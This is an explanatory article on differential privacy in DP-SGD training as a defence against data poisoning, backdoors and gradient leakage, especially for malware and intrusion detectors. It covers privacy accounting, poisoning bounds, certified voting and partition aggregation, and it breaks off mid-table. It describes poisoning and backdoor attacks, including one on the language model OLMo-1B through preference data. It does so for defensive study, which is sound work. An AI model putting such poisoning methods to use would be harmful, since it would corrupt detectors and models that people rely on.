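# Differential privacy as a defence against poisoning and data leakage in training, and its cost in intrusion and malware detection

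## Private training and attacks on gradients

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that a random procedure run on data has nearly the same distribution of outputs whether or not the data includes any one record. It began as a way to publish statistics from databases, such as the average bill at a hospital, without exposing any individual patient. Machine-learning developers now use it to train models, usually through a method called DP-SGD, which limits how much one training record can change the model and adds random noise to mask the remaining influence. Google trained its language model VaultGemma this way, and Meta maintains an open-source library for the method called Opacus.

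Differentially private training limits the influence of any single record on a model, which looks useful for security as well as privacy. Attackers rely on that influence both when they plant bad records in a training set and when they try to recover a record from the trained model. Both attacks are real concerns for developers of malware and intrusion detectors, because these detectors learn partly from files and traffic that attackers wrote, and the rest of the training data is often confidential. But clipping gradients and adding noise reduce accuracy, which leads a detector to miss more attacks or raise more false alarms.

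### How a record reaches the model

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. A toy malware detector might take two measurements of a file, x₁ and x₂, and compute the score s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters. Real models have thousands to billions of them. A loss function gives each prediction a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label y; here it could be (s − y)². The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, each showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step the other way and repeats this many times:

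θ(new) = θ(old) − η · gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of records each time and averages their gradients.

For the toy detector, the gradient on one file is 2(s − y) · (x₁, x₂). A file that the model gets badly wrong therefore produces a large gradient and a large change to the model's weights. The gradient is also a multiple of the file's measurements, so anyone who sees it learns a good deal about the file.

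Gradient descent uses the training examples only to compute the gradient, as *Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing* (2022) points out. A planted record can therefore affect the parameters only through the gradient. This limited use of the data also makes private training possible, because DP survives any later computation that does not go back to the data. If the gradients satisfy DP, so does every model built from them. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) describes neural network training as essentially a post-processing of gradients.

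In practice, private data can also leak through steps that the privacy accounting leaves out. Developers often first rescale their data by the mean and variance of the whole dataset. In *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy*, van Dijk and Nguyen (2023) note that every rescaled record then depends on all the others. Ponomareva and colleagues also list choosing settings through trial runs on private data, and batch normalisation layers, which rescale each example by the statistics of its batch. A careful implementation has to remove these steps or include them in the privacy accounting.

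### The definition

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard form. A random procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for any set S of possible outcomes,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Ignoring δ, the factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1. If the finished detector passes a particular file as harmless in 1 of 100 training runs without a certain record, it can do so in at most 2.7 of 100 runs with that record. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, so an outcome that occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs without the record could occur in up to 30 of 100 with it. An observer who starts at even odds on whether a record was in the data can reach at most 73% certainty at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. These limits hold even against an observer who knows every other record in the dataset, which real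 attackers seldom do.

δ allows for rare failures. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of being fully exposed, so a dataset of 100,000 records with δ = 0.00001 would expose one record on average. Practitioners therefore keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

Ponomareva and colleagues call ε up to 1 a strong guarantee and ε up to 10 a reasonable one. Above 10, they consider ε alone insufficient evidence of anonymity. Google's Spanish keyboard model, an early public deployment, had ε = 8.9. These tiers are for privacy, and an ε that is reasonable for anonymity may not be small enough to stop a poisoner.

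How D and D′ are allowed to differ matters for poisoning. Most papers let them differ by the addition or removal of one record. Others let one record be replaced by another, which for the same ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee. Under the more common definition, an attacker who inserts a record makes one change, while one who tampers with an existing record makes two, a removal and an addition.

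### One step of DP-SGD

The simplest idea would be to train normally and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected it because nobody has a useful bound on how much the final parameters of a neural network depend on one record, and enough noise for the worst case would wreck the model. They put the limit inside each training step instead:

1. Draw a batch. Each of the N records enters independently with probability q = L/N, so that L is the expected batch size.
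2. Compute the gradient g of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip. Replace g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and C is the clipping norm. A gradient no longer than C stays as it is; a longer one shrinks to length C and keeps its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add to every coordinate of the sum a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σC. The noise multiplier σ thus measures the noise in units of the clipping norm.
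5. Divide by L, multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.

Suppose a model has two parameters, C = 1, σ = 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the batch holds three records, as expected:

| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.67 | (0.6, 0.3) |
| B | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.67 | (0.3, 0.6) |
| X | (−30, −40) | 50 | (−0.6, −0.8) |

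Ordinary SGD would average the raw gradients to (−9.7, −13.0) and raise the parameters by about 0.97 and 1.30. Records A and B would each produce a small decrease, so the increase is due entirely to X. After clipping, the gradients sum to (0.3, 0.1), so A and B slightly outweigh X. Suppose the noise is (0.5, −0.7). The noisy sum is then (0.8, −0.6) and the average is about (0.27, −0.20), so the parameters change by −0.027 and +0.020.

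X still has more influence than either of the other records, because its clipped gradient has length 1 and theirs have length 0.67. Clipping limits every record's gradient without identifying the bad records. To limit X's influence, it also has to happen before averaging. Ordinary deep learning usually clips the batch average instead, which here would shorten (−9.7, −13.0) to about (−0.6, −0.8), and X would still determine the update.

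The noise in this example flipped the sign of the second coordinate because the batch was so small. With 1,000 records like A, 1,000 like B and a single X, the clipped sum would be (899.4, 899.2), while the noise would still have a standard deviation of 1. Private training therefore works best with large batches and large datasets. It is also slower than ordinary training, because it needs a gradient for each record and common software is built to compute one for the whole batch.

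The amount of noise the guarantee requires depends on how batches are drawn. Van Dijk and Nguyen explain that if every batch has the same size, a changed record replaces another, so the two sums can be 2C apart and the noise must double. Random batch sizes avoid this as long as the attacker does not learn the actual size.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, observed that the standard analysis covers the noisy sum but not the final division that turns it into an average. If the divisor depends on the number of records, adding or removing one record slightly changes the spread of the noise, which an observer can measure more easily when the model has many parameters. The team calculated that in some settings an attacker who misses half of the cases would raise a false alarm less than 20% of the time, whereas the published guarantee implied more than 40%.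 They then ran privacy audits on four published training methods, three of which rely on Opacus, by attacking them to measure real leakage. All four leaked more than the standard analysis permits. The audits used small datasets and single steps, so they do not show how much a full-size training run leaks, but a reported ε may be somewhat too low.

### Adding up the steps

Every training step uses the data again and loses some privacy. The procedure that totals this loss is called the accountant. The crudest accountant adds up the ε and δ of all the steps, and after thousands of steps the total is too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

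That sum is too pessimistic for two reasons. A record that enters a batch with probability 0.01 is left out of about 99 steps in 100, and nothing about it can leak in those steps. The noise also varies, so few steps reveal much. The privacy loss for an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the record to its probability without it. Abadi and colleagues treated this loss as a random quantity and tracked its moments, which are averages that describe the shape of its distribution, including rare large values. Their "moments accountant" adds bounds on the logarithms of these moments from step to step and converts the total into ε and δ only at the end. In their example, with σ = 4, batches of 1% of the data, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, it gives ε of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem.

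For a fixed δ, the total ε grows roughly as q√T/σ, where T is the number of steps. Quadrupling the number of steps about doubles ε, and doubling the noise multiplier halves it. The clipping norm does not appear in the formula because the noise scales with the norm.

Later accountants have tightened the bounds on ε further. For a million records, batches of 5,000 and σ = 1, Ponomareva and colleagues compare a moments-type accountant with a newer one that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss. For one pass over the data, the older method gives ε = 1.2 and the newer gives 0.59; for 100 passes, they give 4.95 and 4.62. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes other variants, including one that handles non-Gaussian noise and one that relies on the central limit theorem.

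A better privacy accountant gives a smaller ε for the same model without changing the clipping or noise that an attacker faces, so two papers that report different ε may describe training runs that are equally hard to poison. Some reported values are also wrong. Ponomareva and colleagues say it is common to shuffle the data and go through it in order, but to report the stronger guarantee that holds only for randomly sampled batches.

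### What counts as a record, and who adds the noise

The privacy unit is what counts as a "record" in the definition. OpenDP's *The Local Model* illustrates the choice with taxi trips. A guarantee for each person hides whether that person took any taxis. A guarantee for each trip hides a single ride but may reveal roughly how many rides the person took. A guarantee for each user account lies between the two, since a person can open a new account for every trip.

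In a network detector, the unit that differential privacy protects might be one connection, one machine or one organisation. An attacker who hijacks a single machine can produce thousands of connections, and a guarantee for one connection implies only a weaker guarantee for a group of them. The alternative is to clip at the level of the larger unit. This is common in federated learning, where clients such as phones or companies keep their data and send only model updates to a server. In DP-FedAvg, each client trains for several steps on its own data, and the limit C applies to the whole resulting change in the parameters, so the maximum size of that change is the same whether the client has ten records or 10,000.

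Who can see the raw data also depends on where the noise is added. With central noise, a trusted server receives the raw data or raw updates, clips them and adds noise once to the sum. The privacy guarantee then holds against outsiders who see the model, but not against the server or anyone who breaks into it. With client-side noise, each participant adds noise before anything leaves the device. Apple collects typing data from its users in this way. The blog "Ted is writing things" lists ε = 16 for Apple's feature that learns new words, with one user's data for one day as the unit of privacy. The version of DP-SGD that van Dijk and Nguyen analyse also has each client clip its gradients and add noise before transmitting them.

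Adding noise on the client side distorts the total more than adding it at a trusted server, because each client must add enough noise to protect its own update. If 10,000 clients each add independent noise of standard deviation 1, the noise in the sum has standard deviation 100. If a cryptographic protocol reveals only the sum to the server, each client can instead add noise of standard deviation 0.01. The noise in the sum then has standard deviation 1, as if a trusted server had added it.

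In defending against poisoning, where updates are clipped matters at least as much as where noise is added. A server that does the clipping can cap a hostile client's update like any other, but a hostile client can skip the step if clients are left to clip their own updates.

### The attacks

The attacks fall into two families, those that change the model and those that read something out of it.

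| Attack | What the attacker does | Link to gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Plants records that make the model worse on all inputs | Acts through the gradients of the planted records |
| Targeted poisoning | Plants records that change the answer on a few chosen inputs | Acts through the gradients of the planted records |
| Backdoor | Plants records that teach the model to misbehave when an input contains a chosen trigger | Acts through the gradients of the planted records |
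| Model poisoning | Joins shared training and sends a false update | Puts a false update in place of an honest one |
| Gradient inversion | Reconstructs training inputs from gradients | Reads gradients |
| Membership inference | Decides whether a given record was in the training data | Usually reads the finished model; stronger versions also read updates |

The first known poisoning attack in computer security was in 2006, against software that wrote signatures for network worms, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Indiscriminate attacks of this sort are fairly easy to notice because they lower every measure of performance. Targeted attacks are harder to notice. In one case NIST describes, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which led to misclassification of that family. Researchers have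 also planted backdoors in classifiers of Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. The attacker often controls only the files, because antivirus engines supply the labels, and attacks that can't change the labels usually need more planted records.

All three kinds of data poisoning depend on the gradients that the victim's own training computes. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reported that gradients on poisoned data were commonly much longer than those on clean data and pointed in different directions. Clipping limits the length of gradients, so it does less against an attack that relies on their direction. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe one such attack, in which the poisoned records produce gradients aligned with the attacker's goal. Clipping does not change these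 gradients if they are of ordinary length.

Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom. Goldblum and colleagues consider it realistic for a hostile client to control its data, labels and the update it sends, although it sees only a small part of the training data. According to NIST, clipping and DP can reduce model poisoning but not stop it completely, and they usually lower accuracy.

Whether DP-SGD protects against a leakage attack depends on what the attacker can see. The usual guarantee covers the noisy sums and everything computed from them, including the final model and its predictions. It therefore limits how well any membership inference test on the finished model can work, including the simplest, which checks whether the model's loss on a record is unusually low. Gradient inversion against a single client targets the update on its way to the server or just after it arrives,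 so noise that the server adds later gives no protection. Only client-side noise, or cryptography that hides the individual updates, protects against this attack.

Researchers disagree about whether private training defends against poisoning. One view is that DP limits poisoning by bounding each record's influence. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that DP restricts what an attacker can achieve with a small number of records. Another view is that the protection comes from clipping, which restrains the abnormal gradients found in the gradient-shaping experiments, whether or not the noise is large enough for a meaningful ε. A third is that noise can help an attacker hide, because, as Goldblum and colleagues warn, manipulated data and updates can be mistaken for the randomness that DP adds deliberately.

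## The case that bounded influence limits poisoning

If planting one file in a malware detector's training data reliably made the detector classify a certain program as harmless, anyone could learn whether that file was in the data by submitting the program and checking the verdict. Differential privacy rules out any reliable test for the presence of a single record, so it also rules out this attack.

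This argument holds however the attacker made the file, so it covers wrong labels, altered files, backdoor triggers and methods not yet invented. The defender also does not have to identify the poisoned record. Filters that search for suspicious records are less general, and attackers have repeatedly found ways round defences built against particular attacks.

But attackers seldom plant only one record, and protection weakens as they plant more. The value of the argument depends on how fast that happens, which Ma and colleagues were the first to quantify.

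### The theorem

The attacker in their analysis knows the whole training set, the training procedure and the noise distribution, but not the noise actually drawn. The attacker can change, add or delete up to k records. A cost function gives each trained model a number, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. If the aim is to get one program past a detector, the cost could be 1 when the detector flags the program and 0 when it does not.

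Because private training is random, the attacker can only aim for a low average. Write J(D) for the average cost over many training runs on the dataset D. In the detector example, J(D) is simply the probability that a freshly trained detector flags the program. For a cost that is never negative and a guarantee with δ = 0, the proof takes four steps:

1. Let D′ differ from D in one record, and consider all models whose cost exceeds some number a. The definition of DP holds for every set of outcomes, including this one, so Pr(cost on D > a) ≤ e^ε · Pr(cost on D′ > a).
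2. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve of Pr(cost > a) as a runs upwards from 0. The inequality holds at every a, so it also holds for the areas: J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D′).
3. Dividing by e^ε gives J(D′) ≥ e^(−ε) · J(D). One changed record can therefore cut the expected cost by a factor of e^ε at most.
4. An attacker who changes k records could have changed them one at a time. Each change multiplies the cost by at least e^(−ε), so after k of them

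J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean data)

The last step uses group privacy, the weaker guarantee that DP gives for several records at once. When δ = 0, a procedure that satisfies DP with ε for one record satisfies it with kε for k records.

The theorem also gives a minimum size for an attack. To cut the expected cost to 1/τ of its clean value, the attacker must change at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

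records, rounded up. For a tenfold cut, ln τ is about 2.30, which means 3 records at ε = 1 and 24 at ε = 0.1.

| ε | Fewest records for a tenfold cut | Fewest records for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

No attack can succeed with fewer records than these minimums, but real attacks may need far more, and those that Ma and colleagues built fell short of the theoretical limit. In the last row, however, where ε = 8, the theorem allows a single record to cut the cost by a factor of 2,981, so it offers almost no protection at a privacy level common in deployed systems. The researchers Matthew Jagielski and Alina Oprea object that any protection such systems have must come from somewhere else.

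The second half of the theorem, which covers costs that are never positive, often gives a much better bound. Suppose the clean detector flags the program in 99% of training runs, and the attacker changes three records at ε = 1. The first half guarantees only that the detector will still flag the program in 4.9% of runs (99% times e^(−3)). The second half applies if we score the attacker's success instead, with a cost of −1 for each miss. It shows that the miss rate can grow by a factor of at most e³, from 1% to about 20%, so the detector still flags the program in at least about 80% of runs. With four changed records, this guarantee drops to 45%. With five, the second half gives no guarantee and the first half guarantees 0.7%.

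The theorem's guarantee is therefore strongest where the clean detector is already very reliable. It is weak for a borderline file that the clean detector misses in 30% of runs. After two records are changed at ε = 1, the theorem guarantees only that the detector still flags the file in at least 9.5% of runs.

### What δ does to the bound

The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD always leaves δ above zero, and δ compounds. Each further record multiplies the δ accumulated so far by e^ε and adds a new δ, so for k records the total is

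δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for a single record, the group δ is 0.0009 for 5 records, 0.13 for 10, 0.95 for 12 and about 2.6 for 13. Every procedure satisfies DP once δ reaches 1, so the group guarantee provides no protection for 13 or more records.

Ma and colleagues extended their theorem to this case by also assuming that the cost has a maximum. δ makes almost no difference when only a handful of records are poisoned. However, the lower bound on the expected cost now reaches zero after a finite number of poisoned records, whereas with δ = 0 the attacker could never bring the expected cost to zero. With the same ε and δ, the bound reaches zero at 13 records if the clean model's cost is at its maximum, and at 10 if it is a tenth of the maximum.

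Much of this collapse is an artefact of describing a training run by a single (ε, δ) pair. The same run satisfies DP for infinitely many pairs, with a larger ε going with a smaller δ. The function that lists them all is called the run's privacy profile. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that this profile carries the same information as the full curve of error rates achievable by an attacker testing whether one record was used in training. A group privacy guarantee computed from a single pair uses only one point on the profile and discards the rest.

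### From average cost to a certified prediction

Certified prediction lets a defender check whether the verdict on a particular file is safe, which a guarantee averaged over training runs does not establish. The defender trains many models on the same data, with fresh noise each time, and has every model classify the file. The class with the most votes becomes the prediction, and the certificate is the largest number of changed training records that provably cannot overturn the vote.

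Suppose there are two classes and the winner has 99% of the votes. At ε = 1, each changed record can multiply the loser's share by at most e, so one, two, three and four changed records can raise it from 1% to at most 2.7%, 7.4%, 20% and 55%. The prediction is therefore certified against three changed records, since a fourth could give the loser a majority. The certificate holds even though the planted records are present in every training run, because each run draws its own noise and the single-run guarantee limits how far the expected share can move.

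Using the whole curve instead of one (ε, δ) pair gives a considerably larger number. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) provides the tool for this, measuring privacy by the difficulty of membership inference. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if inferring whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from the standard normal distribution or the same distribution shifted by μ. When μ is small, the two distributions overlap almost completely. *Gaussian Differential Private Bootstrap by Subsampling* (2025) gives the rule for one noisy sum. If one record can change the sum by up to Δ, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation Δ/μ gives μ-Gaussian DP.

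Changing k records shifts the curve by kμ at most. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. If the winning class has a share p on clean data, its share on poisoned data cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − kμ)

The winner keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, that is, as long as

k < Φ⁻¹(p) / μ

For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33. With μ = 0.27, the limit is 2.33/0.27 ≈ 8.6, so the vote withstands up to eight changed records. With eight changed, the winner still has at least 56.6% of the vote, but with nine its share could drop to 45.9%.

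A μ of 0.27 corresponds almost exactly to ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001, so the two right-hand columns below describe the same training:

| Winner's share of the vote | Records certified from ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 | Records certified from μ = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 4 |
| 99% | 3 | 8 |
| 99.9% | 6 | 11 |

However, even with a better mathematical analysis, weak privacy gives little protection against poisoning. At ε = 8 with the same δ, μ is about 1.7, and a 99% vote withstands only one poisoned record.

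These certificates cover the vote, not any single trained model. In the example with eight changed records, the winner may hold as little as 56.6% of the vote, so up to 43.4% of individual training runs could give the wrong answer. A company that ships one private model is relying on a single run, so the certificate does not apply to its product, although the bound on average cost still does.

A single model can also be certified, but by a different method. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows one training procedure step by step and computes a region that contains every set of parameters training could reach under any permitted change to the data. If all the models in that region give the same prediction for an input, no permitted change can alter that prediction. The method needs neither voting nor noise. However, the region also includes parameters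 that training could not reach, so the method can fail to certify a prediction that no attacker could change.

### More privacy can mean fewer certificates

Stronger privacy means a lower ε, which should let a vote withstand more poisoned records. It also requires more noise, which makes the models less accurate and their votes closer. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) studied which effect is larger in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. The privacy unit was the user, so k counted hostile users. A trusted server clipped each user's update and added the noise. Hostile users could send any update, and some attackers in the experiments multiplied theirs by 50, but the server's clipping cut these updates back to the permitted length.

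They averaged the models' confidence in each class rather than counting votes. If F₁ and F₂ are the average confidences in the top two classes, the prediction is safe for every k below

(1/2ε) · ln[ (F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

Stronger privacy increases the factor 1/2ε, but it also brings the two confidences closer together, which shrinks the logarithm. The best certificate therefore comes at an intermediate level of privacy.

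The experiments confirmed this. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 200 users and the easy task of telling 0 from 1, the largest certificate covered roughly four hostile users. It came at an ε of about 0.63, where the model was 97% accurate on clean data. Certificates covered fewer hostile users when privacy was stronger or weaker. The best ε was about 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds in the CIFAR image dataset and about 0.22 for classifying the mood of tweets.

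The limit on MNIST came partly from δ, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.0029 for only 200 users. With that δ and ε = 0.63, their formula gives a ceiling of about 4.5 malicious users even when the models are completely certain, so higher accuracy could not have extended the guarantee to a fifth. Small federations of companies or hospitals would have the same problem, since a δ suited to a few hundred participants is large.

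The team also certified the attacker's cost, extending the theorem of Ma and colleagues to federated learning and adding an upper bound. This certificate always improved with stronger privacy. The two results are compatible because the cost bound only compares the poisoned model with the clean one, however accurate the clean model is, whereas certified predictions are affected by the accuracy lost to stronger privacy. For a detector, certified prediction is the more useful measure.

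The value of ε alone does not determine how many hostile users a system can withstand. Models trained with the same ε but different clipping rules had different certificates, and no rule was best on all three datasets. Certificates also shrank when data differed more from user to user, because the shared model became less accurate.

The same theorems hold for federated learning with single records as the privacy unit, but under the stricter assumption that hostile clients poison only their data and run the training program honestly. The theorems need this assumption because each client does its own clipping and adds its own noise.

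### Certificates for dozens of records

The certificates so far cover few changed records compared with the hundreds of files an attacker could plausibly plant in a malware dataset of a million. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) reported much larger certificates in *Enhancing the Antidote*. They trained 1,000 private models on each of two 60,000-image datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 500 on subsets of CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs. On Fashion-MNIST, 52.21% of test images received a correct prediction certified against 80 changed records, compared with 27.23% for the best earlier method.

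Much of the gain came from a new way to compute group privacy. Liu and colleagues derived the group guarantee from how batches are sampled, rather than by multiplying the guarantee for one record. If each record enters a batch with probability q, at least one of r planted records does so with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r. They put this higher probability into the standard formula and left the noise level unchanged.

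*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) identified an error in this step. Clipping limits each record's gradient to length C, so r records in the same batch can move the sum by up to rC, but the 2023 formula allowed for only C. The corrected formula divides the noise multiplier by r. The published percentages and the claimed lead over earlier methods therefore depend on an invalid bound.

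The correction is safe but very pessimistic, because it treats every batch that contains any planted record as if it contained all of them. With 80 planted records in a dataset of 60,000 and batches of 128, about 84% of batches contain no planted records, 14% contain exactly one, and only 1.3% contain two or more.

The 2026 method uses the exact probabilities of drawing zero, one, two or more planted records in a batch to compute the privacy profile of one training step, then combines the profiles of all the steps numerically. It also treats additions and removals separately and checks every possible mixture of the two. With 100 changes there are 101 mixtures, from all additions to all removals. Checking each one gives a stronger certificate than using a single bound that covers them all.

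To turn a profile into a certificate, let p₁ be a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, and let δ(ε) be the profile for a given mixture. The prediction is safe if, for every mixture,

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is the lowest vote share the winner can fall to, and one minus the second term is the highest share the runner-up can reach. The condition therefore requires the winner's lowest share to exceed the runner-up's highest. Because ε runs over all values, the calculation uses the entire profile. For DP-SGD with additions and removals, no method that uses only the vote shares and the privacy analysis can certify more.

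The same framework can also cover attackers who alter the file they want misclassified, as a backdoor attacker does by inserting a trigger. An ordinary poisoning certificate guarantees only that planted records did not change the verdict on the triggered file, which a model trained on clean data might also have misclassified. The 2026 certificates also rely on noise added to the input, and guarantee that the poisoned models' vote on the altered file matches the clean models' vote on the original. They cover only alterations below a stated size, which suits faint patterns in images better than malware, whose authors can often append data freely.

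### Partition voting, a certified rival without noise

A defender can obtain certificates without DP. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by splitting the training data. A hash function assigns each record to one of several partitions, based only on the record itself. The defender trains a separate model on each partition and combines their predictions by vote. A planted record can enter only one partition, so it can change only one vote.

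The certificate comes from counting votes. If 80 of 100 models call a file malicious and 20 call it harmless, an attacker must flip 30 votes to produce a tie. The prediction therefore withstands 30 added or removed records if ties are resolved as malicious, and 29 otherwise. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, since its old and new versions may fall into different partitions. The certificate is exact and involves no probabilities if training on each partition is deterministic.

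Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 insertions. The equivalent figure was nine on CIFAR-10 and 20 on a set of German traffic signs. The figures differ because each model in the vote learns from only a small partition of the training data. A vote can be certified against at most half as many insertions as there are models, so withstanding 500 takes more than 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 60 of MNIST's 60,000 images. That is enough to learn handwritten digits, but too few for photographs.

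Later work improved the trade-off without adding noise. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cuts the data into smaller pieces and lets each piece contribute to several models. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes.

The 2026 privacy-profile paper compared private training with partition voting on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It used a network already trained on public photographs, a noise multiplier of 3, batches of 128 and eight passes over the data. At this noise level, DP-SGD behaves almost like a single Gaussian mechanism, so the simple formula k < Φ⁻¹(p)/μ gives a fair idea of what it can certify. For these settings μ is about 0.048 on CIFAR-10. The table sets the result beside partition voting with 100 partitions, which was the number used in the paper for CIFAR-10:

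| Winner's share of the vote | Private training, records certified (approximate) | 100 partitions, records certified (ties aside) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14 | 25 |
| 90% | 26 | 40 |
| 99% | 48 | 49 |

At equal vote shares, partitioning is never worse here, and it is much better when the vote is closer. But the shares will not be equal in practice, because each partition model trains on only 500 images, while each private model trains on all 50,000 with added noise. Which method certifies more predictions depends on whether scarce data or noisy gradients do more harm on the task.

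On MNIST, the same private training has a μ of about 0.044 and can certify about 53 records at a 99% vote. That is roughly a tenth of what Levine and Feizi certified for half the test images. Matching their figure would require raising the noise multiplier from 3 to about 28. So for easy tasks with plentiful data, partitioning looks like the better choice for a defender who cares only about poisoning.

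These private models also had unusually strong privacy. A μ of 0.048 corresponds to an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 0.00001, far below the ε of 8.9 that Google reported for its Spanish keyboard. The certificates for dozens of records therefore come from a level of noise that few deployed systems use, and they cover fewer records with every further pass over the data. The public pretraining also matters because it leaves less to learn in the private stage.

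Partition voting can also help against attacks too large for its certificate to cover. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack on a small language model, OLMo-1B, that tampered with 10% of the data recording which answers people prefer. That is far more than the ten tampered records against which a vote of 20 models could certify robustness. For the target on which the attack worked best, splitting the data among 20 models still cut the attack's success rate from 47.0% to 1.9%.

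### What the vote costs

Every certificate from private training requires the defender to estimate vote shares, and a good estimate takes many models. Suppose 1,000 models all agree on a file. Allowing a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the defender can conclude only that the true vote share is at least 99.3%. With μ = 0.27, this certifies the prediction against up to nine poisoned records. If 10,000 models all agreed, the certificate would cover eleven.

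The defender can train the models in parallel and reuse them for every file. Even so, Liu and colleagues expected the amount of computation to limit the method to systems that are particularly sensitive to attack. An antivirus company that retrains its detector every day would have to train all the models again each time. Partition voting takes much less computation to train, since 100 models, each trained on 1% of the data, together process about as many records per pass as one ordinary model. Both methods have to run all their models on every new file.

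The vote also weakens privacy. Xie and colleagues point out that training each additional model uses the sensitive data again, so by the simplest accounting 1,000 models at ε = 0.63 have a total ε of 630. Under Gaussian accounting the privacy loss grows more slowly, with μ increasing only as the square root of the number of models. But 1,000 models with μ = 0.27 still have a combined μ of about 8.5, at which an observer with access to all of them could, in the worst case, tell almost without error whether a given record was in the data. A developer who releases a single model keeps the original privacy guarantee but cannot offer a certified vote.

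## The case that clipping protects and privacy does not

DP-SGD has weakened poisoning attacks in experiments where the noise was far too small to certify anything, and even in experiments with no noise. Some researchers conclude that the protection comes from clipping, and that the privacy guarantee adds little or does harm. Their main evidence is a 2020 study of gradients and a 2021 study of private logistic regression.

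### What poisoned gradients look like

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a linear model to tell dresses from coats on 10,800 Fashion-MNIST images. They added 100 pictures of a dress with a coat overlaid, all labelled as dresses. These pictures produced longer gradients than the clean images. The cosine similarity between the two sets of gradients was negative, so the added pictures pushed the parameters in roughly the opposite direction. Both differences became clearer as the overlaid coat became more visible. In a small neural network that had already learned the clean images, the gap in length was larger because the clean gradients had shrunk.

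Backdoors had a weaker effect on gradient length. The team pasted a white square onto 1% of the training images, labelled them "coat" and retrained the network. The planted images had unusually long gradients in the early passes, but the difference disappeared as the network learned the square. Clipping therefore mostly affects a backdoor before the model has learned the trigger. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that poisoned gradients also tend to be longer in federated training, whenever the attack begins.

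Hong and colleagues proposed "gradient shaping", meaning any defence that limits the length of gradients and reduces differences in their direction. They used DP-SGD and a variant based on the Adam optimiser because these were available off the shelf, and they did not compute ε.

### Results by attack

The experiments used Fashion-MNIST, the CIFAR-10 photographs and Purchase-100, a set of customer purchase records in 100 classes. The models were linear classifiers, small neural networks and convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The table gives the share of the model's accuracy that poisoning destroyed for the two indiscriminate attacks, and the attack success rate for the targeted attacks.

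| Attack | Data | No defence | Clipping alone | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | Fashion-MNIST | 2.8% | 1.1% (C = 4) | Worse than clipping alone |
| Strong indiscriminate attack | Fashion-MNIST | 17.8% | 21.7% (C = 2) | Similar to no defence |
| One planted record | Purchase-100 | 46.6% | 9.3% (C = 0.1) | 9.0% (C = 4, σ = 0.01) |
| One planted record | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 21.0% (C = 0.1) | 21.2% (σ = 0.4) |
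| Several planted records | Purchase-100 | 100% | At least 94.7% | 7.1% (C = 4, σ = 0.4) |

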